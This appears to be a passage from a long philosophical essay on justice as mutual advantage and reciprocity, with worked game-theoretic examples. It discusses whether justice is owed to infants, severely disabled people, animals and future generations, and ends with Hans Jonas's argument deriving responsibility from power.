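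It is also doubtful that the weak party can keep its 2 units. The proviso forbids the strong party to take them, but Gauthier's bargainers accept the proviso because they want others to cooperate willingly. In Lehning's account of the theory, the prospect of mutual advantage brings rights into play. A strong party with nothing to gain from cooperation has no such reason to accept the proviso. In *Justice and Reciprocity*, the political theorist Andrew Lister (2010) writes that Brian Barry rejected justice as mutual advantage mainly because of such cases. As Lister summarises the objection, very powerful parties can dominate others instead of cooperating with them, so a requirement that cooperation benefit everyone can permit deeply unjust rules.

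### Why the weak party's withdrawal has to matter

A defender of mutual advantage might reply that the strong party will have to deal with the weak one again. Repeated dealings can make restraint worthwhile for the strong party, and a simple calculation shows when they do.

Suppose that in each round the strong party receives R = 3 if both sides cooperate, T = 5 if it cheats while the other side cooperates, and P = 1 if cooperation has broken down. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the strong party values a unit of payoff in the next round compared with a unit now. It is low if the party is impatient or thinks the dealings will soon end.

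Suppose the weak party cooperates until the strong party cheats, and then withdraws for good. If the strong party always cooperates, it receives R in every round, which is worth R ÷ (1 − δ) in total. If it cheats at once, it receives T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

R ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

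δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2 ÷ 4, or one half. A strong party with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by cheating, so it should cooperate.

If the strong party loses nothing when the weak party withdraws, P rises to 3. The threshold becomes (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3) = 1, which no party that discounts the future at all can reach. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 32. Cheating is worth 2 more at every discount factor below 1, because the strong party gains 2 in the first round and loses nothing afterwards.

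The surplus is again zero, because cooperation no longer gives the strong party anything it could not get alone. Constrained maximisation does not solve the problem either. A constrained maximiser would give up the 5 to keep an agreement worth 3, but she has no reason to make the agreement if she gets 3 without it.

The calculation leaves out everyone except the company and the hamlet. If the town would stop buying electricity from a company that robbed the hamlet, the company would lose sales by robbing it. The hamlet would then be safe for as long as the town cared what happened to it and the company needed the town's business.

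On most theories, all this would concern only motive, and the company might have a duty to leave the hamlet's property alone even if it had no selfish reason to do so. But the mutual-advantage view bases duties on benefit, so it cannot explain such a duty if restraint never benefits the company. A defender can follow Hume and say that the theory covers only justice, while humanity requires decent treatment. The defender then concedes that the weakest people have to rely on a duty that mutual advantage does not explain.

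### Owing a return as a matter of fairness

Allen Buchanan distinguished two kinds of reciprocity in his 1990 article "Justice as Reciprocity Versus Subject-Centered Justice". The self-interested kind corresponds to mutual advantage. The fairness-based kind is a form of fair return, in which people in a cooperative scheme owe the other contributors a fair share even if they could get away with giving less. Buchanan contrasted both with subject-centred justice, which gives people at least some claims because of their needs or capacities, whatever they contribute.

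The two versions differ when the weak have already helped the strong. Suppose the strong party can make 18 alone because of a machine that the weak party helped to build for very little pay. The strong party would lose nothing now if the weak party left, so self-interested reciprocity gives it no reason to share. Fairness can still require a return for the work on the machine. If the weak party did not help build the machine and has given the strong party nothing else, neither version supports a claim to a share.

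Lawrence Becker defends fair return in *Reciprocity* (1986). He treats reciprocity as a virtue, a settled disposition to return good in proportion to the good received, to make amends for harm, and to resist evil without doing evil in return. He holds that we can owe a return even for benefits we never asked for, such as the households' clearing of the river.

A proportionate return is harder to define. Suppose the company has a machine that could do in an hour what takes the households two days. An hour of the machine's time would match the benefit the company received but fall far short of the households' effort. The more unequal the parties are, the further apart these two measures can be.

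People with power have sometimes settled this question in their own favour. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, David Johnston's history of justice describes an ancient world in which equals returned good for good and bad for bad in equal measure, while between unequals the higher-ranking person received more of the benefits and lighter punishments. People of low rank could still claim whatever was due to their station, so reciprocity gave them some protection, but on terms that treated the hierarchy as natural.

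What people start with also matters in modern versions. In *Three Questions*, White discusses a proposal for "egalitarian reciprocity" and asks whether it is fair to enforce a duty to contribute regardless of how assets and opportunities are distributed. A household with no tools may be able to give less to the river-clearing than one with a barge, even if both are equally willing.

Buchanan's deepest objection is about who counts as a contributor. In a passage that Schmidtz (2012) quotes in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Buchanan argues that justice as reciprocity cannot even recognise what may be the greatest injustice, "morally arbitrary exclusion from the class of subjects of justice". Suppose the river households could choose a plan in which everyone hauls timber, and an elderly couple can contribute nothing, or one in which some people haul while others watch for debris, and the couple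 can do their share. If the households choose the first plan and then say they owe non-contributors nothing, they have excluded the couple by their own choice, but there are no grounds for objecting under a theory based only on who contributed under the chosen plan.

Schmidtz replies that people receive much of what they are due from each other and not from the basic structure of society, so a principle can be important without settling every question about that structure. This is a good defence of reciprocity as one part of justice, but it does not answer Buchanan if reciprocity is supposed to be all of justice. Schmidtz agrees that a theory should include some account of the framework in which people exchange benefits.

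Nielsen doubts that fair reciprocity is a separate position, arguing that it either is too indeterminate to guide anyone or reduces to mutual advantage. The river-clearing example counts against the claim that it reduces to mutual advantage, because fairness gives the company a reason to help that advantage does not. The charge of indeterminacy is harder to answer, because fairness alone does not determine whether the company owes an hour of work or two days.

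### Is Rawls's theory prudential?

John Rawls is the hardest philosopher to place on either side of Buchanan's distinction. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if a "veil of ignorance" hid their talents, social position and aims from them. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities of income and wealth only when these benefit the worst off (the difference principle).

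Sen thinks Rawls's theory is prudential in the end, because its reasoning depends on what each person can gain from cooperation. Some of Rawls's text supports this reading. Rawls describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and the people behind the veil of ignorance choose principles to further their own ends. Lister points out that Rawls also assumes that even people with a sense of justice will do their part only if they believe others will do theirs.

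Rawls's defenders reply that the people behind the veil of ignorance are self-interested, but the citizens who use this thought experiment to think about justice have different motives. A girl who has to cut a cake without knowing which slice she will get may cut it evenly out of greed, but her father set that rule because he wanted the slices to be fair. Samuel Freeman makes this kind of argument in his defence of Rawls, which Lister summarises. Rawls also always measured mutual benefit against a fair baseline.

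Rawls's view of power also counts against Sen's reading. He writes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice, and he holds that we owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, whether or not they can retaliate or be useful to us. Hume denied that we would owe justice to his weak but rational creatures, but Rawls would say that we do if they could understand and act on principles of justice.

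Gauthier's complaints about Rawls are further evidence that Rawls's theory does not depend on individual advantage, since Gauthier should have found it appealing if it did. He objected that if we treat talents as a common asset, as Rawls proposes, "morality demands the giving of free rides". Lehning thinks this objection is unfair, because talented people can earn more under the difference principle when their larger share also improves the position of the worst off. Even so, the dispute shows how far apart the two theories are.

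In the example of the twenty units, Rawls would not start from the 10 and 2 that the parties would produce alone, because he thinks it makes no sense to ask what people would have produced outside society and then adjust their shares to match. His principle applies to institutions, not to two bargainers, but a simplified version shows the difference. If the total were 20 however the parties divided it, the principle would give them 10 each. Suppose instead that the strong party worked less under equal shares, so that the total fell to 14 and each received 7. A division of 12 and 8 would then be better, because the weak party would get 8 instead of 7. This calculation does not use what the strong party would produce alone.

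If the strong party could make 18 alone, it would do better to leave than to accept 12. Rawls's theory does not easily resolve this case, because it treats society as something people are born into, not a venture they can quit for a better offer. If the strong party nevertheless stopped cooperating and supported itself, it would be unclear whether the weak party still had a claim to a fair share or only to help when in need.

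"Prudential" therefore describes Gauthier's theory much better than Rawls's, but Sen's wider objection to reciprocity does not depend on that word. Allan Gibbard places Rawls's theory between egoism and impartiality, with citizens who sincerely want to treat well those who treat them well. Barry answered that even sincere reciprocity gives benefits in return for benefits and can exclude people who have none to give, such as some people with severe disabilities. If Gibbard describes Rawls correctly, Sen is wrong about why Rawls's citizens cooperate but may still be right that some duties of justice do not come from cooperation.

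### Duties that depend on assurance

Lister tries to keep reciprocity in Rawls's theory while avoiding this exclusion. He asks why a person should be free not to share fairly when others will not. If the reason is that she would lose too much by sharing, as Hume's good man would by respecting the ruffians' property, then the size of her loss excuses her rather than the lack of reciprocity, and she would have to share whenever she would lose little by it.

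Lister's own answer is that the purpose of distributive justice is a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals, which one person cannot create alone. Someone who shares fairly with a man who would never do the same may be generous, but the two of them do not yet stand to each other as equals. If the purpose were instead to reduce undeserved inequality, one person's fair sharing would achieve something even if nobody else joined in.

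Lister (2011) argues in *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* that egalitarian duties are not debts for benefits already received. They have another ground, but they are limited when people lack reasonable assurance that others will comply. According to a summary from Queen's University (2025), his 2024 book calls reciprocity "a limiting condition on other duties". In the dam example, the sluice manager might have a duty to the people of the hamlet because they are his equals, while what it requires of him depends partly on whether they would do the same for him.

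Lister's condition applies to people unwilling to reciprocate, not to those unable to. A person who cannot contribute shows nobody disrespect, so on Lister's view she keeps her claim to a share of what society produces. This is a considerable improvement on both of Buchanan's versions, but it still denies justice, though not humane treatment, to beings who could never enter a relationship of mutual recognition.

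Many duties do not depend on assurance. We must not murder or torture people even if they would do it to us, and we must save a drowning man if we can do so with little effort or risk, even if he would not save us. Lister explains that these duties protect something important outside the relationship, such as a life, and that what they require does not depend on comparing one person's share with another's. A duty to share equally does depend on that comparison, and it can apply when both parties are already well off. The duties to repair damage and to help set up just institutions are also unconditional, although helping to set up just institutions requires only a limited sacrifice.

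Institutions matter because people who want to share fairly may not know whether others want to as well. Lister compares their position to a stag hunt, in which each hunter prefers to hunt the stag with the others but will go after a hare if he fears that they won't turn up. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by cheating a willing partner. In the repeated game above, this would be like changing T from 5 to 2, so that cheating scored less than cooperating even in the first round. Public rules backed by some threat of force can reassure people who are already willing to share fairly that others will do the same.

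It is less clear what people owe each other beyond obeying just rules. *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness* (Lloyd 2025) examines whether Rawls requires citizens to set self-interest aside when they decide how to work and invest. G. A. Cohen argued that people who really accepted the difference principle would not demand very high pay for using talents they happen to have. Lister replies that nobody has to give up this advantage without assurance that others will do the same.

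Lister accepts a limit to this reply in a case from Seana Shiffrin. A white worker learns that her employer is racist and could use this to negotiate a higher salary than her colleagues. Lister finds it plausible that she must not do so, even if every other white worker would. Using the employer's racism would help keep other people second-class citizens, whereas a gifted musician who accepts a high fee need not be exploiting anything unjust in her audience's taste for music.

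Under this theory, therefore, if the hamlet's people will go thirsty and the company can prevent this at little cost, it has a duty to aid them whatever they would do in return. Any claim they make to a share of the company's profits, however, depends on fair institutions and on assurance that they would share too if their positions were reversed.

Such assurance is hard to get when one side has nearly all the power. The hamlet has never controlled a reservoir, so nobody knows how it would behave if it did, and a company that wants to keep its profits can easily assume it would behave badly. Lister's unconditional duty to help establish just institutions partly closes this loophole. If the company could help create an arrangement that bound both sides but refuses to, it cannot use the lack of one as an excuse for not sharing.

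## People and animals that can give nothing back

Lister protects people who cannot contribute by asking only whether they would reciprocate if they could. A theory that asks what people actually contribute has no such protection, and its critics argue as follows:

1. We owe justice only to those who contribute to the benefits of cooperation.
2. Some beings cannot contribute.
3. We owe those beings justice all the same.

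These statements cannot all be true, and the critics conclude that the first is false. This is the exclusion objection. Much of the literature calls it the vulnerability objection and uses "vulnerable" for people who cannot contribute.

Gauthier rejects the third statement. In a passage of *Morals by Agreement* quoted in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden 2019), he accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Peter Vallentyne's summary of the theory, in a note to *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt 2022), adds children to the list. The theory excludes these groups because they offer able-bodied adults nothing the adults could not get without the groups' agreement.

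Gauthier knew that this would offend his readers' intuitions, and he told them to trust the theory instead. He asked what weight an intuition could have if morality is to fit within rational choice. But the critics doubt that it fits. Someone who is more certain that a baby has moral claims than that morality is a branch of rational choice can reasonably reject the theory.

Martha Nussbaum makes the best-known version of the objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argues that the social contract tradition merges the question of who designs a society's basic principles with the question of whom those principles are for. The designers have to be able to reason and bargain, but that doesn't mean the principles should be only for people who can. For example, doctors and parents write the rules of a neonatal ward for the newborns' benefit.

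Nussbaum makes this objection to Rawls as well as Gauthier. Lister reports that she also criticises the Kantian side of Rawls's theory, which ties justice to the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good. People with serious mental impairments may lack both. Samuel Freeman replies that Rawls called these capacities sufficient, not necessary, for a claim to justice. This reply shows that Rawls's theory does not exclude such people, but it does not establish that they have a claim.

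### Duties to someone and duties about someone

A woman promises her neighbour that she will feed his dog while he is away. Her duty is about the dog, but she owes it to the neighbour, and he can release her from it. Suppose he does so while the dog is locked in her kitchen. If it would still be wrong for her to let it starve, she has another duty that the neighbour cannot cancel, and she presumably owes that one to the dog.

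Many replies to the exclusion objection show only that somebody has a reason to see that the helpless are looked after. Van Schoelandt distinguishes whether vulnerable people would receive the benefits of justice from whether anyone owes them those benefits. They might receive food and shelter by luck, or because the strong owe it to each other to provide for the vulnerable. For each reply, then, we can ask whether other people could release the strong from the duty, and whether the dependent person or animal would have any complaint if they did.

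### Infants

A baby contributes nothing now but may contribute a lot in thirty years. A defender of mutual advantage can treat feeding her as an investment, and for most babies it is probably a good one, since every society will need nurses and taxpayers.

Suppose two babies are in the village clinic, one healthy and one with an illness that will kill her before she is two. The investment argument gives the nurse a reason to feed the healthy baby, but none to feed the dying one or treat her pain. Yet hardly anyone thinks the nurse owes the dying baby less.

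The argument also gives healthy babies little protection, because it supports whichever upbringing most benefits the adults. If adults got more out of children by raising them as bonded labourers than by sending them to school, self-interest would favour bonded labour, and the children could not bargain for anything better until they grew up.

Fair return has a different problem. It can explain why a grown woman may owe her parents something for feeding her, but not why they owed her milk when she was a week old. The prospect of a future return gives adults a reason to keep most babies alive, but if the adults agreed to do without that return, a baby would have no complaint under either theory.

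### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never produce as much as they need. One way to include them is to reject the second statement and look for contributions that others have missed.

Whether an impairment disables someone depends partly on the society she lives in. A person who cannot climb stairs has much less difficulty where buildings have ramps, and a person who finds it hard to process information may do well where most work is physical. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, accepts this but points out that self-interested people would redesign their workplaces only if the extra work they gained was worth more than the redesign cost. The same applies to rehabilitation, so a person's claim to justice would depend on how much it cost to accommodate or rehabilitate her.

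Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested in 2005 that people with permanent and severe disabilities contribute by being trusting, which raises the general level of trust and so benefits everyone. Eriksson replies that people can be trusting without being disabled, so the extra trust may not be worth what the others give up for it. She adds that disabled people vary as much as anyone else, and some are not trusting at all. Even where the suggestion succeeds, it makes their claim on others depend on a service, so a man who had learned from bad treatment to distrust everyone would have a weaker claim.

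Other writers appeal to love, suggesting that dependent people may repay their carers with affection, or may have a claim because someone who contributes loves them. Eriksson finds the first idea unattractive because a person whose food depended on making her carer feel loved could not safely object to abuse. On the second idea, the duty concerns the dependent person but is owed to someone else. If others feed a disabled man because his mother contributes and would be distressed if they did not, they owe it to her. He may lose this protection when she dies, if no other contributor loves him.

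Defenders of Rawls propose to include disabled people at a later stage. Freeman would use Ronald Dworkin's hypothetical insurance scheme, which bases support on the cover people would have bought against disability if they had all faced the same risk. Jonathan Quong appeals to the natural duty to aid those in distress, and argues that a state may force everyone to do their part when aid takes many people's efforts. Lister thinks both proposals look ad hoc if the basic principles still apply only to full contributors. Quong's proposal at least explains a duty to the disabled person herself, because her distress is the reason for it, but that duty does not rest on reciprocity.

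In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, points out that someone who looks after a wholly dependent person has to put that person's needs before her own. The carer has less time to earn money and less freedom to leave a bad marriage or a bad employer, so she becomes dependent herself. Kittay calls for a public principle that she names *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Under this principle, the rest of society should support carers in the same way.

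This is a form of reciprocity, but the return comes from someone other than the person who received the care. The baby does not repay the mother, and the mother does not repay the doula. It explains well why society owes carers something, since they do necessary work that others would otherwise have to do. But the work is necessary only if the dependent person ought to have care. If a disabled man's carer gave up and society decided not to replace her, society would have no carer to support. Kittay thinks the man would still have a claim to care, because she holds that his need is itself a reason for others to care for him. Her principle of support for carers therefore depends on a prior duty to the man himself, which his need explains even if he gives nothing back.

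In T. M. Scanlon's theory, obligations to a person don't depend on what that person contributes. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected. A man who cannot understand principles cannot reject them, so Scanlon considers letting a trustee object on his behalf. A trustee would reject a principle that let others leave the man in a cold room to save fuel, because he would be cold. This explains a duty to the man himself, since the trustee has no claim of her own and cannot waive his.

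The idea of a trustee does not explain why we should appoint one for the man and not for an armchair. Scanlon answers that trusteeship makes sense only for beings that have a good of their own, and for human beings he also gives weight to their being born to us. So the main reason to appoint a trustee for the man is that he can fare well or badly, and the trustee is a way of making sure that people take this into account.

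### Vanderschraaf's game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf 2011), Peter Vanderschraaf keeps the theory of justice as mutual advantage but argues that it does not require people to contribute before they can receive anything. The rules might require contributions only from those who can make them. His Provider-Recipient game, which he developed further in *Strategic Justice* (2019), shows how self-interested people could keep such a rule.

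The game has an indefinite number of rounds. Each round randomly pairs the members of a community and assigns them roles. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer her partner. If the partner is an active recipient, he can accept the offer or reject it, and rejecting it destroys the whole good. If he is inactive, he must take whatever she leaves him. Ordinary members play all of these roles at different times, as people fall ill and recover.

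An inactive partner cannot punish a stingy provider, so other members have to do it. Everybody starts out innocent and becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one, however generous. If others follow these rules, a provider who cheats an inactive partner gains half a good today, but active partners reject her later offers and nobody shares with her when she is ill. Sharing with everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody does better by departing from it alone.

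This works only if the members know who is guilty, the game is likely to continue long enough for punishment to matter, and the members expect to need help themselves. Vanderschraaf considers a member who meets an inactive partner every time he is a provider. According to Eriksson, this member still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients, if he is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

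We can reproduce this figure by assuming that a share is worth the square root of its size, so that the first half of a loaf is worth more than the second, and by leaving out rounds in which the member is an active recipient. If everyone shares, he gets half a good in every round, worth √½, or about 0.707. If nobody shares with inactive partners, he gets a whole good, worth 1, whenever he is active, and nothing when he is not. If p is the proportion of rounds in which he is inactive, sharing is better for him when

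√½ > 1 − p, or p > 1 − √½ ≈ 0.2929

In Vanderschraaf's model, people who expect to be ill now and then have a selfish reason to look after the sick. The model also covers people who are asleep. Eriksson objects that it does not cover people who are always inactive, if others can tell who they are.

To see why, suppose under the same assumptions that an ordinary member is a provider in six rounds out of ten and inactive in the other four. Of the six partners he meets as a provider, four are ordinary members who are ill that day and two are permanently inactive.

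| Whom providers share with | Ordinary member's total over ten rounds | Permanently inactive member's total |
|---|---|---|
| No inactive partner | 6.00 | 0 |
| Every inactive partner | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Inactive partners who will recover | 7.66 | 0 |

As Vanderschraaf says, ordinary members do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing with nobody. But they do better still by sharing with everyone except the two people who will never be providers. They could enforce that rule with the same punishments if giving such people nothing didn't count as an offence.

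Vanderschraaf could reply that he set out to show only that self-interested people can share with everyone, and that he has done so. Eriksson agrees that this is no small achievement. But the right system of punishment can keep almost any behaviour going among self-interested people, even leaving half their bread on a rock for the gulls. Vanderschraaf still has to explain why such people would choose to punish each other for excluding someone whose exclusion benefits them all. Eriksson thinks he can do this only by bringing in a moral assumption of the kind he criticises Gauthier for using. Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection for the vulnerable, and says its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice.

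Sugden doubts that a relationship with someone who can never give anything back is mutually advantageous. He studies a game modelled on British workmen who held collections for sick colleagues before the welfare state. Two farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but neither would make that agreement with a man who could never help. Sugden thinks people include such a man either because they have lived by "everyone who is not sick should contribute" and find it a small step to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", or because they see that it would be inhumane to refuse him a benefit they have set up for themselves.

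In the game, providers enforce on each other the duty to share with a permanently inactive man. If they all decided to stop, the theory would give no grounds for saying that they had wronged him. It therefore explains a duty concerning him, but not one owed to him. Sugden's appeal to humanity could explain a duty owed to him, but it relies on a motive that is not part of the game.

### Animals

Some animals do give something back. Cows give milk, and dogs guard property. On the mutual-advantage view, this gives them no claim on people, because people can take the milk and keep the dog without reaching any agreement with the animals.

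Working animals fare better under the principle of fair return. A horse that hauled timber for a company for twenty years has a better claim to a field in its old age than a fox that has done nothing for anyone. Kant thought gratitude to an old horse or dog was fitting, but he held that a person owes this duty to himself, because cruelty to animals dulls the sympathy he needs in dealing with other people. The duty therefore concerns the horse but is not owed to it. This implies that a man who beat the horse in secret, and whose character could not get any worse, would do nothing wrong as far as the horse is concerned. Even if we reject Kant's restriction and say the duty is owed to the horse, fair return gives us no duty to the fox, although a trap would hurt it just as much.

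Vanderschraaf's theory can include the fox. He argues in the same article that once people no longer have to contribute, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to some non-human creatures and to human embryos. He concludes that the theory's real problem may be that it includes too much. He later argued that communities would probably stop at human beings, because everyone can easily recognise that boundary. But this is a reason of convenience, and whether a fox has a claim can hardly depend on how easy the rule is to remember.

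A trustee could speak for the fox as she did for the disabled man, since it too can fare well or badly. Scanlon was more hesitant about animals, and left open whether our duties to them belong to what we owe to each other or to a wider part of morality. Nussbaum includes animals among those whom principles of justice are for. Like Sen's appeal to our superior strength, her view does not depend on what the animal has done for us.

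### Future generations

Suppose the dam company can save money by using a cheap concrete that will fail in a hundred and fifty years. The company has power over the people who will live below the dam then, and they can do nothing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that justice can seem not to apply between people who are not contemporaries, because they lack direct reciprocity. According to *A Contract on Future Generations?*, the collective action problem here is more severe than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because the first generation to save for its successors gives up what it saves and gets nothing back.

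Gauthier replied that generations overlap. Each person cooperates with people older and younger than himself, who cooperate with others in turn, so a chain of cooperation runs from the remote past to the far future. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, illustrates the idea with a man who wants his daughter to look after him in old age. She will one day need care from a nephew who is not yet born and who will give it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Unless her father sets that sum aside, she will save her time and money for her own old age rather than care for him. If paying for care would cost him more than £10,000, he is better off providing for the nephew, even though the two may never be alive at the same time.

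Joseph Heath turned the idea into a repeated game, which Arrhenius simplifies. Everyone lives through four periods of twenty years, so four people of different ages are alive in each period. If x of them cooperate, each cooperator gets 2x and anyone who cheats gets 2x + 3. If nobody cooperates, each gets 3. The strategy is to cooperate until your last period, when nobody can punish you any longer, but to stop for good if anyone cheats before their last period. A person who follows this strategy gets 6 in each of the first three periods and 9 in the last, for a total of 27. Someone who cheats in her first period gets 7 and then 3 in each of the other three, for a total of 16.

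Now suppose the people in the first period can use a fertiliser that gives them a bigger harvest but makes the soil useless from the fifth period on. Heath argues that they would ruin themselves by using it. In the fourth period nobody would have future harvests to protect, so everyone would cheat. People in the third period would expect this and cheat too, and so on back to the first.

Arrhenius distrusts this kind of backward reasoning, but his main reply is that much damage is temporary. If the soil recovers after a single bad period, a young person in the fourth period gets 22 by cooperating whenever doing so will benefit them later, and only 14 by cheating. People therefore keep cooperating, and those who used the fertiliser escape punishment. They get 3 more each, while everyone alive in the fifth period gets only 3. Their successors can then do the same. In another case, the first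 generation leaves its successors so poor that they would get nothing without cooperating. They have to cooperate, so the poorer they are left, the less they can threaten to withhold cooperation.

Even an unbroken chain of reciprocity would create the wrong kind of duty. The father saves for the nephew because his daughter's help depends on it. If she found another way to provide for her old age, she could release her father from the duty, and the nephew would have no grounds for complaint.

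Other philosophers appeal to indirect reciprocity. In the ascending version, people of working age pay for the pensions of the old and expect the young to pay for theirs later. This may explain what we owe our parents' generation, but it gives the unborn only payments to make. The descending version is more promising. It holds that because we received roads, medicine and a habitable valley from earlier generations and cannot give anything back to the dead, we should pass on something comparable. Axel Gosseries has examined both versions in detail.

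Brian Barry objected to the descending version of reciprocity, on which we repay what we inherited by providing for later generations. If someone gives me a toffee apple out of the blue and I enjoy it, he saw no reason why I should have even the slightest duty to give toffee apples to others. Inheritance is less like a casual gift if earlier people built the dam partly for those who would come later and asked them to look after it. But then neglecting the dam betrays the builders' trust, and the duty seems to be owed to them, though it concerns their descendants. The account also implies that people who inherited nothing worth having owe nothing to later generations. On this view, a generation born into a poisoned valley could poison it further without violating any duty to its children.

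*Why we need future generations* instead defends direct reciprocity, arguing that unborn people already benefit us because we expect them to exist. Private lenders and shareholders put up £9.5 billion for the Channel Tunnel in return for a concession that now runs for 99 years. Many of the passengers whose fares would repay them had not been born. Without the prospect of those passengers, there would have been less reason to lend the money or employ the tunnel's 15,000 workers. The paper argues that, in return, we should leave future people well enough off to carry on the projects we start.

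This does show that future people are more useful to us than Gauthier's critics assume. But the benefit comes from our own expectation, and unborn people cannot withdraw it if we treat them badly in ways that lenders don't notice. Under this argument, the duty can also lapse if it burdens us more than the expectation benefits us. Such a duty would probably stop the company from ruining the valley in thirty years, but it would do little to protect the people under the cheap concrete, who will arrive long after the company's bonds have matured.

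### Calling it humanity

Hume imagined weak but rational creatures and said we would owe them humanity, not justice. His answer would also fit all the people and animals that can give nothing back. Rawls also thought we should not expect any account of justice to cover all cases of right and wrong.

Sugden argues that calling our duties to the vulnerable duties of humanity rather than justice diminishes them less than people suppose. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that a father has a duty to care for his children and that a rich man must share some of what he does not need with those in want. Sugden sees no sign that Hume thought such duties weaker than the duty to repay a debt. The law could also enforce them. English parishes in Hume's day were legally required to relieve the destitute, and they taxed property to do so. On this reading, humanity and justice differ only in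 what causes us to feel bound, and Sugden sees nothing more to want if the vulnerable get their due.

A claim of justice can entitle someone to a share of a benefit, even when a claim of humanity would not. Suppose a town receives part of a dam's profits and pays each resident £100 a year. One resident, a woman with a severe cognitive disability, lives in a home where she is warm, well fed and kindly treated. If she has only a claim of humanity, the town may already have met it and can leave her out of the payments. If she has a claim of justice, she gets £100 like everyone else, and her guardian can spend it on music she likes.

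The label can also affect who gets to complain. Treating a benefit as charity makes it easier to cut the benefit when money is short and to expect thanks for it until then. Sugden can fairly say that his duties of humanity need not work like this. But if they are as strict as justice, can be enforced, and entitle the woman herself to object when the town leaves her out, it is hard to see what she would still lose under Gauthier's exclusion.

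## Whether power creates an obligation or only selects who must act

A sick baby's hunger is a reason for somebody to feed her, but it does not settle who. The nurse on her ward seems to be the one who should, because she has the power to feed the baby and a man in another country does not. This inference needs another premise, because "I can affect your life" is about what a person can do and does not entail "I owe you something", which is about what she ought to do. A burglar who can pick locks could accept the first statement about every household in the street and deny the second. Philosophers who connect power with obligation have had at least three different premises in mind.

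### Three possible premises

On the source reading, power itself creates the duty. The dam company owes the hamlet something because it controls the hamlet's water. On the trigger reading, the reason for the duty is something about the people of the hamlet, such as their worth or their thirst, but nobody has a duty to them until somebody has power over their wells. On the selection reading, everyone already has a duty to see that people do not die of thirst, and power determines who must carry it out. Sen's modest conclusion, that a person with power must consider using it, is compatible with all three.

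The trigger and selection readings differ on what people who lack the power owe. Suppose a disease that nobody can treat kills a few hundred children a year, and then a chemist finds a drug that works. On the trigger reading, nobody owed the children treatment until she found the drug, and now she owes it to them. On the selection reading, everyone owed them help all along, which might have meant paying for research, and people who cannot make the drug should now share her costs.

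### Jonas's argument from living things

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known attempt to derive obligation from power, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984). He thought technology had given people the power to destroy the conditions of life on earth, and that older ethical theories had no place for a duty to preserve those conditions. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, describes his view as a reversal. People had traditionally answered to someone above them, such as God or a king, whereas Jonas wanted the powerful to answer to whatever is fragile and depends on them.

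Jonas separates this kind of responsibility from contract. Someone who breaks an agreement neglects a duty, but Jonas would not call him irresponsible, because the parties to an agreement bind each other as equals. Responsibility in his sense is one-sided and concerns whatever is within reach of my power and either depends on that power or is endangered by it.

Jonas's two models are the parent and the statesman. Each looks after the whole of other people's lives, must do so without a break, and has to think about a future they will not control. However, neither model separates power from other possible sources of obligation, because most parents brought the child into the world and most statesmen sought their office. According to Moser, Jonas replies in the case of parents that people feel responsible at the sight of a baby even when it is not theirs.

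He also wanted to explain why they are right to feel this. His explanation has roughly six steps:

1. Living things work to keep themselves alive, so their own existence is not a matter of indifference to them.
2. Nature therefore contains purposes, and did so before there were any human beings.
3. Where there is a purpose, things can be good or bad for it.
4. Having purposes at all is good in itself, and better than having none.
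5. What is good in itself ought to exist, and if its existence depends on someone's free choice, that person has a duty to preserve it.
6. Human beings now have power over the rest of life, and only they can take responsibility for it, so the duty is theirs.

*Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis 2019) sets out the examples Jonas uses to defend the second step. A hammer is for hammering, but the purpose belongs to the person who made or uses it. A court is for doing justice, and it can work only if the people who serve on it share that aim. A cat lies in wait for a mouse to pounce on it and eats it to relieve its hunger, though it has no plan in mind. Jonas concludes that purposes do not require conscious intentions and that even the simplest organisms have them.

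Someone could accept all of this and still object to what follows, because being good for a purpose gives nobody a reason to serve that purpose. A well-made thumbscrew is good for crushing thumbs, but that is no reason to crush them. The fourth step is supposed to close this gap. Jonas supports it by arguing that anyone who denies the value of purposes is pursuing a purpose in denying it. According to Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, Jonas calls this denial "the paradox of a purpose-denying purpose". But a person can write a letter arguing that letters are overrated without contradicting herself.

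Jonas also moves from the fact that each living thing values its own life to the claim that all life has objective value. In Chernilo's account, the concern for survival becomes objective because every living thing has it. The conclusion does not follow. Every runner in a race wants to win, but each wants a different result. A tapeworm strives to stay alive as other organisms do, but its host has no duty to help it.

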